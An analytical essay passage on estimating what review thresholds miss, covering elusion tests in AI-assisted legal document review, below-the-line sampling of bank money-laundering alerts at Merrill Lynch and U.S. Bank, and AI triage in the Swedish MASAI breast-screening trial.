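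The judge sided with the plaintiffs because such checks help ensure that the search is reasonable, as a lawyer must certify. The two sides log any disagreements over sampled documents and take them to the court if they can't settle them. The plaintiffs may only use the documents Uber marked irrelevant for that purpose. The judge also told the parties to work out how to measure end-to-end recall, which is the share of all responsive documents that the review finds, counting those removed earlier by search terms or software. The order sets no minimum recall and lets Uber apply search terms before the software. The plaintiffs had proposed discussing remedies if recall fell below 80%, but the judge said that even recall below 70% would not necessarily make the review inadequate.

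In his article for ACEDS, Forrest writes that the court rejected a plan by Uber to sample only the unread documents. The March 2024 order doesn't bear this out. Uber's own draft already covered documents marked relevant, documents marked not relevant and unread documents, and the two sides were fighting over how much the plaintiffs could see. (Forrest, who was the plaintiffs' expert, cites a filing from May 2024 but gives the docket number of a different case, about insulin prices. Grossman was Uber's expert.)

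In the insulin case, the defendant Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits, wanted to check its review with an "elusion set" that left out documents its lawyers had reviewed for quality control, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh rejected this in April 2025, finding that it could make the recall figure "opaque and potentially unreliable". She ordered the Broiler Chicken method instead, with a sample from the full set of documents.

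In the passage that ACEDS quotes, she accepts that a producing party is still best placed to choose how it searches, and says she is reluctant to impose the other side's measures. But Express Scripts had to satisfy her that its check was reasonable, and on a limited record it had not. Her ruling is not a general ban on elusion tests. A special master in Pennsylvania had earlier taken a similar view of partial checks. According to *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* (2022), the special master found the defendants' method unreasonable partly because it measured recall for only part of the process, but also recommended rejecting the plaintiffs' motion.

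Express Scripts won several other points. It did not have to fix a stopping point in advance or commit to a binding recall target, though it agreed to aim for at least 70%. For the time being, it also did not have to say which pile each sampled document came from. Without that information, the plaintiffs can't tell whether the software or the reviewers missed relevant documents. They also can't recalculate recall, because a relevant document counts for more in some samples than in others. In Forrest's example, one from the unread sample represents 2,000 documents, while one from the "marked relevant" sample represents 500.

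### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In the Uber and insulin cases, software chose documents for people to read, but in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (also listed in court records as *Crowder v. LinkedIn*), a generative model made the relevance decisions itself. Subscribers to LinkedIn's Premium service accuse the company of monopolising professional social networking. LinkedIn first ran 25 search strings over the files of 19 people, which left 204,444 documents. It then used Relativity's aiR for Review, the product that Redgrave tested, to make the final relevance decisions. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that people checked only samples from each category of the tool's answers.

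The plaintiffs asked the court to stop LinkedIn from filtering with search strings, to make it run the tool over all 19 people's files, and to make it disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the output. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order she signed on 30 June 2026. The plaintiffs never challenged the use of AI for final decisions.

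The magistrate judge noted that the plaintiffs had not argued that the search strings used for filtering were too narrow. Two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so running all the files through the tool would have been expensive. She told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days. No further order on them had surfaced by early August, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

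The judge gave two reasons for refusing the figures, both quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). First, the order governing electronic documents in the case required a party only to disclose that it would use technology-assisted review, and LinkedIn had done so. Second, the request was "discovery on discovery", a demand for information about how an opponent searched rather than about the facts of the case. Courts disfavour such demands unless the requesting party can point to a specific deficiency in what it received. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the 204,444 documents, and she held that the number alone was not enough.

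Andrew Peck wrote the first judicial opinion approving technology-assisted review, in 2012, and now works at a law firm. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls Schulte the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final relevance decisions. "Accept" overstates the ruling, since nobody had asked the judge to forbid the practice.

The elusion estimate would have been more informative here than in an active-learning review. The tool made the final decisions, so there was no large set of documents that people had read and wrongly rejected. An estimate from a sample of the tool's rejections would therefore account for nearly every relevant document lost from the 204,444, but not for those the search strings had already removed.

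### The case for and against disclosing the figures

Producing parties argue that they know their own files best and owe their opponents a reasonable search, not a perfect one. They say that if an opponent could demand error rates on suspicion alone, every lawsuit would also involve litigation over the search. Under the Uber protocol, for example, any disagreement over a sampled document can end up before the judge. The checks also cost money. Reading a Broiler Chicken sample takes 75 to 100 hours at the 30 to 40 documents an hour that Redgrave's contract reviewers managed, and the reader has to be a lawyer who knows the case. Handing over irrelevant documents may also expose business matters unrelated to the claims.

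They also want the same rule for every technology. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) approves of Schulte for this reason, describing generative AI as another prediction engine in a familiar workflow. The argument has some merit, because contract reviewers in the Redgrave experiment rejected about a third of the relevant documents they read. A stricter test for AI alone could push companies towards human review that is no more accurate.

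The requesting party answers that the rule in Schulte is close to circular. As ComplexDiscovery points out, only the producing party holds the data needed to measure elusion, yet its opponent must find a specific gap before seeing the result. Suppose the tool had marked 20,000 of LinkedIn's documents relevant, and 18,000 of them really were. The plaintiffs would receive the same 20,000 documents whether 1% or 5% of the rejected documents were also relevant, but recall would be 91% in the first case and 66% in the second.

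An outside party can detect some gaps in what a defendant produces. Forrest suggests looking for periods with suspiciously few e-mails, attachments that are mentioned in a message but were never produced, and documents that appear in regulatory filings or come from third parties but not from the defendant. He expects AI to make this kind of search affordable for small legal teams. The search works only when a missing document has left a trace elsewhere, so it would miss an internal memo that no other document mentions.

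The requesting side has the better argument for disclosing error counts. LinkedIn was already having people check samples from every category, so reporting how many errors they found would have taken little extra work. The objections about cost and confidentiality are much stronger against handing over the sampled documents. But the counts would still depend on LinkedIn's own judgment of what was relevant, which is why the Uber plaintiffs wanted to read the sample themselves.

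### How far the rulings conflict

Two days after Judge Beeler signed her order, Thomas Hixson, another magistrate judge in the same district, ruled in another lawsuit against Uber, brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) describes the dispute. Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and said it was 25% done. The FTC thought the implied total of 72,000 was far too low, while Uber expected about 156,000 because the 25% figure excluded Slack messages. Uber's reviewers were marking about 10% of documents responsive, which Uber attributed to broad search terms and the FTC to overly strict reviewers.

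Judge Hixson refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% only 11 days before the production deadline. But he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the first training set, because there was "no real way" to settle the argument without data. Uber objected that these marking decisions revealed its lawyers' thinking, which the law protects. The judge replied that the same logic would protect the responsive documents too, and no review would produce any documents.

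A sample of 300 can reveal a serious problem but measures it only roughly. If 12 of the 300 were relevant, that would suggest the reviewers had rejected about a quarter of the relevant documents they read, with a plausible range of 16% to 38%. The sample would not show how many of the unread documents were relevant.

| Case | Stage of the review | What the requesting side gets |
|---|---|---|
| Broiler Chicken, 2018 | Before it began | Recall, the expert's call and the pile for each sampled document, and the relevant documents missed |
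| Uber passengers, 2024 | Before it began | Recall and the numbers behind it, and a blind reading of the non-privileged sample |
| Insulin Pricing, 2025 | Before it began | Recall and the relevant documents in the sample, but not yet their piles |
| Schulte v. LinkedIn, 2026 | Under way | A description of the process, but no figures |
| FTC v. Uber, 2026 | Close to the deadline | 300 documents marked non-responsive |

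The rulings differ largely because of timing. In the first three cases, the court was still deciding how the review should be checked, so the producing party had to defend its plan. The LinkedIn plaintiffs already had an order on electronic documents and wanted more than it gave them. The title of ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* makes much the same point. In *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) also think that the outcome may have depended on the agreed protocol, and that courts may rule differently where there is none.

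Timing doesn't fully explain why the rulings differ. In a 2024 New York case against the company Exactech, the judge was also choosing a protocol, but according to Sidley (2024) she adopted the producing party's version because the plaintiffs had shown no deficiency in it. They could return to court if they later found one in the documents they received. This is hard to reconcile with the insulin order, which required the producing party to justify its check before the review began. The two California rulings of 2026 also differ. The FTC had a more specific suspicion than the LinkedIn plaintiffs and asked for documents instead of performance figures. Even so, Judge Hixson ordered data to find out whether there was a problem, while Judge Beeler wanted evidence of a problem before she would order data. Neither ruling binds the other judge.

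A requesting party is safest if the two sides agree on how the review will be checked before it begins. In the *Joint Stipulation* (2025) from a lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna, the two sides agreed on a validation protocol and gave the plaintiffs the right to evaluate the sample. Future agreements may also have to cover material that older software never produced. Relativity's tool, for example, generates a reason for each decision and an argument against it. Berman and colleagues consider it an open question whether courts will order companies to disclose those notes or the lawyers' instructions to the model.

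## Money-laundering alerts that scored too low to be investigated

A bank that searches its customers' payments for signs of money laundering has no opposing side with a reason to ask what the search missed, as there would be in a lawsuit. The police don't know which reports they should have received, and US law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed one. Activity that scores too low for an investigation therefore goes unnoticed unless the bank samples it or a regulator asks about it. Bank of America and U.S. Bank both took such samples. According to US authorities, they repeatedly found activity that should have been reported but left their thresholds unchanged for years.

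### From payments to reports

The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations require banks and stockbrokers to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. A firm must report a transaction if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the transaction involves criminal money, evades the Act's requirements, or has no apparent lawful purpose. Firms send these suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The reports are leads for investigators, so firms don't have to prove a crime.

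Large banks process too many payments for people to check each one. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* describes the usual steps. Software applies rules, such as one that raises an alert whenever a cash deposit exceeds €10,000. Each rule typically covers one kind of behaviour, so some banks add models that combine several kinds into a risk score. An analyst then examines the alert and looks for a plausible innocent explanation. If the analyst can't reasonably rule out money laundering, the bank files a report.

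A person decides whether to report a customer, but only if the customer's activity has passed a review threshold. That threshold may be a sum of money set in a rule, a score, or a limit on how many alerts the bank investigates each month.

### Bank of America's 20-point threshold

Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America, relied on its parent's monitoring system but remained responsible for its own reports. On 29 June 2026 it settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) describes how the system worked. A program called Event Processor collected alerts, which the bank called events, from automated monitoring and employees' referrals. It combined events into Event Groups and gave each group a risk score. A group with 20 points or more became a case and was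 investigated. A group with fewer points was not investigated unless new related events raised its score to the threshold. If the group had still not become a case after 13 months, its 13-month-old events "retired" without an investigation, and the younger ones formed a new group.

The order gives no formula for the score, but an example shows how retiring old events could hide a slow pattern. Suppose each event added four points and a customer caused one every four months. No more than four events would ever be under 13 months old, so the group would never score above 16 and nobody would investigate it, however many years the pattern lasted.

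Bank of America and Merrill regularly reviewed samples of the groups under the 20-point threshold to estimate their "SAR Yield", the share that would lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR) if someone investigated them. The SEC found that from at least April 2020, the samples showed high yields for certain groups under the threshold, in some instances higher than the yields of groups above it. The firms did not change the threshold until December 2023.

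A higher yield below the threshold than above it means the score ranked some groups in the wrong order. If one kind of group below the threshold would lead to a report 30% of the time, and another kind above it only 10% of the time, moving 100 investigations from the second kind to the first would produce 20 more reports with no extra staff. Lowering the threshold also reaches the missed groups, but it brings in every other group with the same scores, so it requires more investigations than correcting the score. The SEC published neither the yields nor the new threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the change solved.

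The uninvestigated groups at Merrill involved hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions. They included large transfers in round sums, transfers to or from high-risk places, and cash transactions that customers appeared to have split up to avoid reporting rules. Some involved people named in earlier reports but still scored below 20 points.

After lowering the threshold, the firms reviewed old groups, and Merrill filed what the SEC calls "numerous" late reports. Merrill accepted a censure and a $7.5 million penalty without admitting the findings. It had already settled two SEC cases over unfiled reports, in 2017 and 2023. The bank told Private Banker International that its anti-money-laundering controls are rigorous and that it keeps reviewing and improving its systems.

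The samples became evidence against Merrill. The SEC found that they gave the firm reason to suspect that some low-scoring groups would lead to reports if investigated, and "reason to suspect" is also the wording of the legal duty. The authorities also held it against U.S. Bank that it had stopped sampling, although a compliance department might conclude from Merrill's case that not sampling is safer.

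### The tests that U.S. Bank abandoned

U.S. Bank had more than $340 billion in assets in 2012 and about 30 people investigating possible money laundering. Its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, settled criminal charges in 2018 and agreed that the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York was accurate.

The bank's monitoring software, SearchSpace, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank investigated a fixed number of alerts rather than every alert above a certain score. That number was 1,500 a month in 2004 and 500 by 2009. The bank also ran 22 rules, which it called queries, and capped the alerts from the six that usually produced the most. It acknowledged in internal documents from as early as 2005 that staffing increasingly determined these limits. In June 2013 the report on wire transfers flagged over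 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

A quota can be reasonable if the ranking is good, because the 500 highest-scoring alerts are then the best use of 500 investigations. The bank said it cut the number to free staff for the queries, which were more likely to detect suspicious activity. But a bank has the same duty to report suspicious activity when it is short of staff, and a quota doesn't show how much of that activity it leaves out.

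From at least 2007, U.S. Bank staff tested the alert limits by investigating small samples of alerts that fell just outside them. By October 2009 they had tested 47 alerts that missed the threshold by less than 10%, and 17 of those led to a report (36%, though the internal memo gives 26%). In November 2011 the employee in charge of the tests wrote that the rate had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year on the four queries tested. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) puts the overall average for that year at 50%.

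Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but didn't have enough investigators. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers the tests had identified would eventually rise above the threshold anyway. The analysis behind that claim used a small sample, found that fewer than half did so, and ignored how long it took. U.S. Bancorp later admitted that the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept showing high rates of suspicious activity and it wasn't doing anything about them.

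A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the monthly quota on SearchSpace's scores. The bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds that were nominally based on risk but chosen to produce about as many alerts as before. The monthly number of alerts then ranged from 380 to 610. The caps on queries lasted until 2014. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. In February 2014, a new OCC examiner who had previously worked at the bank found evidence that it was restricting its alerts.

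The bank then had to re-examine old transactions, mostly from six-month periods. This look-back produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, which FinCEN breaks down by cause.

| What the look-back covered | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | 987 | over $220 million |
| Queries, in a separate look-back | 541 | over $90 million |
| Money transfers that the software didn't monitor | 431 | over $12 million |
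| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | over $380 million |
| Total | 2,121 | about $719 million |

The 162 reports in the fourth row account for more than half of the money. They average over $2 million each, compared with about $28,000 for the money transfers. If yield is measured by the number of reports, large and small cases count equally, so a bank that only wants to maximise its yield could send investigators to the small ones.

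U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay $528 million, and the bank owed FinCEN another $70 million. These sums also covered other offences, including the failure to report a large customer's illegal lending business in time. In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. His subordinates and the OCC had warned against the caps. The penalties are far larger than Merrill's, but U.S. Bank staff had also concealed the caps from its regulator, so the difference can't be attributed to the abandoned tests alone.

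### How a below-the-line test works

In a below-the-line test, a bank samples activity that scored under the threshold for investigation and has investigators examine it. The share they would report estimates the false omission rate, as the elusion test does for unread documents. If investigators would report 1% of the sample, compared with 15% of ordinary alerts, the threshold is probably not too high. If they would report 40%, as U.S. Bank's investigators often did, the threshold is almost certainly too high.

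The result depends heavily on where the sample comes from. Suppose a bank with a 20-point threshold has 62,000 uninvestigated groups, of which 1,300 deserve a report.

| Score | Groups | Deserve a report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–19 | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| 10–17 | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| 0–9 | 50,000 | 500 | 1% |

A sample of groups with 18 or 19 points would correctly show that the threshold should come down, but it would give no information about the other 900 missed reports. If the bank applied the sample's 20% rate to everything under the threshold, it would estimate 12,400 missed reports, more than nine times the true number.

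The figures from U.S. Bank fit this pattern. In tests just outside the limits, the bank found reportable activity in 30% to 80% of alerts, while the look-back produced about nine reports per 100 new alerts. The comparison is rough because the look-back covered later years and other kinds of monitoring, and one report can cover several alerts. Still, the difference is a good reason not to apply a rate from just under the threshold to everything below it.

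Sampling only near the threshold can also miss activity whose score is badly wrong. If a kind of fraud usually scores 5 when it should score 25, sampling groups with 18 or 19 points will not reveal it. A stratified sample that covers every band of scores and every kind of activity is much more likely to find it.

Banks often test one rule at a time, so they miss suspicious combinations. Suppose a customer repeatedly deposits slightly less than the cash limit and sends slightly less than the transfer limit to a high-risk country. Most other customers near the cash limit are shopkeepers and the like, and most of those near the transfer limit have family abroad. Each rule's sample would therefore contain few reportable customers, and the bank would leave both limits unchanged. But a customer close to both limits is much more suspicious than one close to only one of them. The Dutch Banking Association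 makes this point about cash deposits followed by transfers to risky places. A better test would sample customers close to several limits at once.

A below-the-line test can't find activity that never received a score. At U.S. Bank, money transfers by people who weren't customers did not pass through SearchSpace. A rule unrelated to scores also suppressed alerts. If an account had caused an alert in the past 90 days, the queries could not raise a new one, however suspicious the activity. A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts, which a lower threshold would not have recovered.

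### Investigators' decisions as a yardstick

All these yields depend on investigators being right. A bank rarely learns whether the activity it reported was criminal, let alone the activity it didn't report. Banks therefore judge their software by their own staff's decisions, such as whether to file a report or drop the customer. According to the Dutch Banking Association, none of these outcomes is a gold standard.

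Investigators who fear a penalty may report harmless activity, which inflates the yield. Others close alerts that deserved a report, as happened at U.S. Bank with the family of Scott Tucker, a payday lender who moved some $2 billion through the bank. In April 2011 the software raised an alert about cash withdrawals by Tucker's brother. An analyst asked the branch to explain them, but the employee there was reluctant to bother a valuable customer. With a 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without a report. The relationship manager replied afterward but didn't explain the cash. The bank's statistics would have counted the alert as a false alarm, but a jury convicted Tucker of fraud and money laundering in 2017.

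The Dutch Banking Association notes that analysts often review below-the-line samples more quickly than ordinary alerts, for example without contacting the customer. A low yield might then reflect a shallow investigation instead of a good threshold. The samples also tend to be small, because analysts are scarce. A bank could borrow the blind reading from the Broiler Chicken protocol, mixing sampled alerts with ordinary ones and investigating them all fully.

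It also helps if the test is run by someone who doesn't manage the software. When the OCC told U.S. Bank to have SearchSpace independently validated, the employee who managed it wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that signing did not mean validating anything. In 2014, an outside consultant sampled 68 accounts below the alert limits and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%), close to what the bank's own staff had found in 2009.

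### What machine-learned scoring changes

Lowering the alert threshold lets a bank catch more suspicious activity, but it also creates more false alerts, which take up analysts' time and can mean intrusive questions for customers. Rules handle this trade-off badly, since most of the alerts they raise turn out to be harmless. Some banks now sort those alerts with a machine-learning model trained on past alerts and their outcomes. This triage model estimates how likely each new alert is to lead to a report and automatically closes the least likely ones.

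Suppose a bank's rules raise 10,000 alerts a month, and 500 of them should lead to a report. A triage model closes 6,000 alerts, including 25 of those 500. Analysts investigate the remaining 4,000 and, if they make no mistakes, file 475 reports. That is about one report for every eight investigations, compared with one for every 20 before the model was used.

The number of reports that reach the authorities depends on how the bank uses the time it saves. If it cuts staff, it files 25 fewer reports a month. If it redirects the 6,000 investigations to activity below the rules' limits, and 2% of them justify a report, they add 120 reports and bring the total to 595.

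The bank can see that its analysts have become more productive, but not that they missed 25 reports. The missed reports make up only 0.4% of the closed alerts, so a sample of 200 closed alerts would most likely contain one or none. The Dutch Banking Association says that precision is usually the only measure a bank can observe directly once a model is in use. The bank has to estimate recall, for instance from below-the-line samples.

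Those samples also matter for retraining, because alerts closed without investigation have no outcome. Without sampling, the next version of the model learns only from alerts that the previous version scored highly. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias, because it comes from measuring accuracy only on cases chosen for checking. When analysts wrongly close an alert, as they did with the one about Tucker's brother, a model trained on their decisions also learns to treat similar activity as harmless.

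A model can have high overall recall and still perform badly on one type of crime. The association mentions a recall target of 95% as an example. At the bank above, 20 of the 500 reportable alerts might involve a rare kind of tax fraud. A model that closed those 20 and no other reportable alerts would meet the target, with a recall of 96%, but detect none of that fraud. The association therefore recommends measuring how well the model covers each type of risk.

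Triage only covers customers whom the rules have flagged. To find suspicious activity among the rest, a bank can have a model score every customer and raise the alerts itself. Before replacing a set of rules with such a model, the bank can check how many previously reported cases the model also catches, a measure the association calls "partial recall". A high figure shows that the model catches most of the old cases, but it doesn't measure suspicious activity that both systems miss.

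### What supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the US guidance on model risk that is in force as of December 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance replaces general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement specific to anti-money-laundering systems. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

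The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and to keep monitoring the model after launch, even if a vendor supplies it. The guidance doesn't mention below-the-line tests, but a bank can hardly learn the outcomes of uninvestigated alerts without a similar test.

The guidance covers machine-learned alert scores but leaves out generative AI, for which banks must work out their own controls. It also leaves out plain rules with no statistical theory behind them, which seem to include the queries U.S. Bank capped. Whether the guidance covers a points system like Event Processor depends on how the points were set, which the SEC doesn't explain in its order.

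The guidance also isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law. The charges against Merrill and U.S. Bank were about unfiled reports and, at U.S. Bank, an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, not about breaking model-risk guidance.

The rules for those programmes may soon change. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas and having bank regulators consult FinCEN before certain enforcement actions. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026) reports that the proposal also encourages effective use of AI in monitoring. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July and would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money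 Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described both as proposals in late October, and FinCEN's version would take effect 12 months after a final rule.

If the proposals become law, banks will find it easier to justify leaving some alerts uninvestigated. They would still need evidence that those alerts are low-risk, and a below-the-line sample is the obvious way to get it. It is less clear how supervisors would treat a bank whose samples show a problem. Merrill's case looks systemic because it applied one threshold to every Event Group for years, but a high yield in a single small category might not look systemic.

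Dutch law requires banks to monitor transactions, and the country's central bank has acknowledged that AI can help them detect suspicious patterns. The Dutch Banking Association, which represents the banks, accepts that any model will miss some suspicious behaviour. It says each bank should decide in advance how much it will tolerate missing, and should show that its main risks remain covered after a triage model has closed alerts. It says banks need not always run the old and new systems side by side before switching.

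Dutch banks will also have to revisit their thresholds. They currently report "unusual" activity, and the national financial intelligence unit decides which of that activity is suspicious. From July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will require them to report suspicious activity instead. The association expects the same methods to work under both systems. But a model trained on past reports predicts what analysts considered unusual. If analysts apply a stricter standard after the change, the model's scores will overstate how many alerts lead to a report.

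## Breast screening in Sweden: one reader or two

A breast-screening programme, unlike a bank, eventually learns about many of the cancers it missed, because the women develop symptoms and a cancer registry records the diagnosis. Researchers in Sweden used such records to test whether programmes can safely use a risk score to decide how many radiologists read each scan.

### How the MASAI trial replaced double reading

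Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). If a scan is hard to judge, two radiologists discuss it and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. (Radiologists call this step "recall", and they use "sensitivity" for what lawyers call recall.)

The second reading takes a lot of work for each extra cancer it finds. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

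Lång's team ran the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. After each woman's scan, a computer randomly assigned her to one of two groups. The analysis covers 105,915 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other group, the program Transpara (version 1.7) first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.

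Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to read the scan before switching on the marks, but they could see the score from the start. The worklist also flagged roughly the top 1% of scans, and radiologists were supposed to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

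The review threshold therefore lay between 9 and 10. Scans with low scores got less review, but every scan had at least one human reader. Lång and colleagues published a breakdown by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

| Score | Readers | Marks | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
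| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

(The software failed to score another 306 scans, which had standard double reading.) The scans with two readers made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers found. But these figures don't measure how many cancers a single reader missed in the low-scoring scans. To find that out, the team had to wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due.

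### The results

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the reading workload for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, published in the *Lancet* in January.

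| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

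Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly clears. The number of readings fell by 44%. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, which would put the saving at about 970 hours, though nobody measured the time actually spent.

The trial mainly tested whether the new method would lead to more interval cancers than double reading. Given how much reading the method could save, the team had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, a limit called a non-inferiority margin. That would have meant about 19 extra interval cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group.

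The observed rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method passed narrowly, because 18% is under the 20% limit. By the usual formula for such intervals, it would have failed with 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82.

The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 could easily be chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its title, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from an expert panel, describes the reduction as non-significant. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*, quotes the trial team's statement that the study was not large enough to show superiority. The interval cancers in the AI group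 also included fewer large tumours (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but those differences could be chance too.

The evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancers is much stronger. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although randomisation should have made the true numbers about equal. Some of the difference is probably slow-growing tumours that women in the control group still have and a later screening will find. The rest may be overdiagnosis, which means finding tumours that would never have caused harm.

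Sensitivity counts both kinds as successes. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 338 / (338 + 82). If that group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more tumours at screening, whether or not they would have become dangerous.

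Hernström and colleagues argue that overdiagnosis is limited, because AI did not increase the number of low-grade in situ cancers (tumours that have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so). But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The next screening round should help to settle the question. If AI merely found cancers earlier, the control group should have more cancers than the AI group in that round. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the three published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

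### Triage, marks and visible scores

In the AI group, most scans had one reader instead of two, the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans, and radiologists knew each scan's score. The trial tested these changes together against double reading in the control group, so it can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the marks.

Having one fewer reader is unlikely to increase the number of cancers found, so the gain probably came from the marks or the visible scores. That gain may also have hidden a loss from single reading. If single reading missed 15 cancers that a second reader would have caught, and the marks and scores helped readers find 91 others, the trial would still have shown a gain of 76. In that case, a hospital that adopted the triage without the marks and scores would find fewer cancers than before.

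Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores so that they would be less inclined to call a woman back when her score was low and more inclined when it was high. The radiologists were told to call back all the women whose scans the software had flagged as the highest risk, except for obvious false alarms, but they called back only 39% of these women.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, provides some indirect evidence about the separate effects. Triage left the number of cancers detected about the same (ratio 1.02, interval 0.98 to 1.07), but this is unsurprising because each triage study had set its threshold to preserve the programme's usual sensitivity. Showing marks to a single reader raised detection by 31%, but that figure comes from two American studies and its interval runs from a 10% fall to a 91% rise.

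MASAI's scans may give a better answer. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the team is now running the same software on the control group's scans, which had no scores during the trial. The researchers can then compare the two groups within each band of scores. Scans scoring 10 had two readers in both groups, so a difference there would come from the marks, the visible scores or the instructions about flagged scans. Scans scoring 1 to 7 had no marks in either group, so a difference there would come from single reading or the visible scores. Separating the effects completely would take a new trial with extra groups, such as one with triage but no marks.

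The results may also depend on who reads the scans. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Only those with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, so a difference in skill between two teams can't explain the results. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, but they then knew which group they were reading for, which could have affected how carefully they looked.

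### Interval cancers as an audit

A screening programme can use interval cancers to find misses without rereading the scans. It matches its list of screened women against a cancer registry. The match covers every woman screened, including those with the lowest scores, and a laboratory has confirmed the cancers. This avoids much of the verification bias that arises when a programme looks for errors only among the women it called back. In litigation and banking, people must examine a sample of the unreviewed cases, and the result depends on their judgment.

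This audit is slow because a programme has to wait up to two years for the cancers to appear, and then for the registry to record them. In MASAI, the last woman had her scan in December 2022 and the results came out in January 2026. If a threshold is too high, a programme could use it for years before the harm shows up in the figures.

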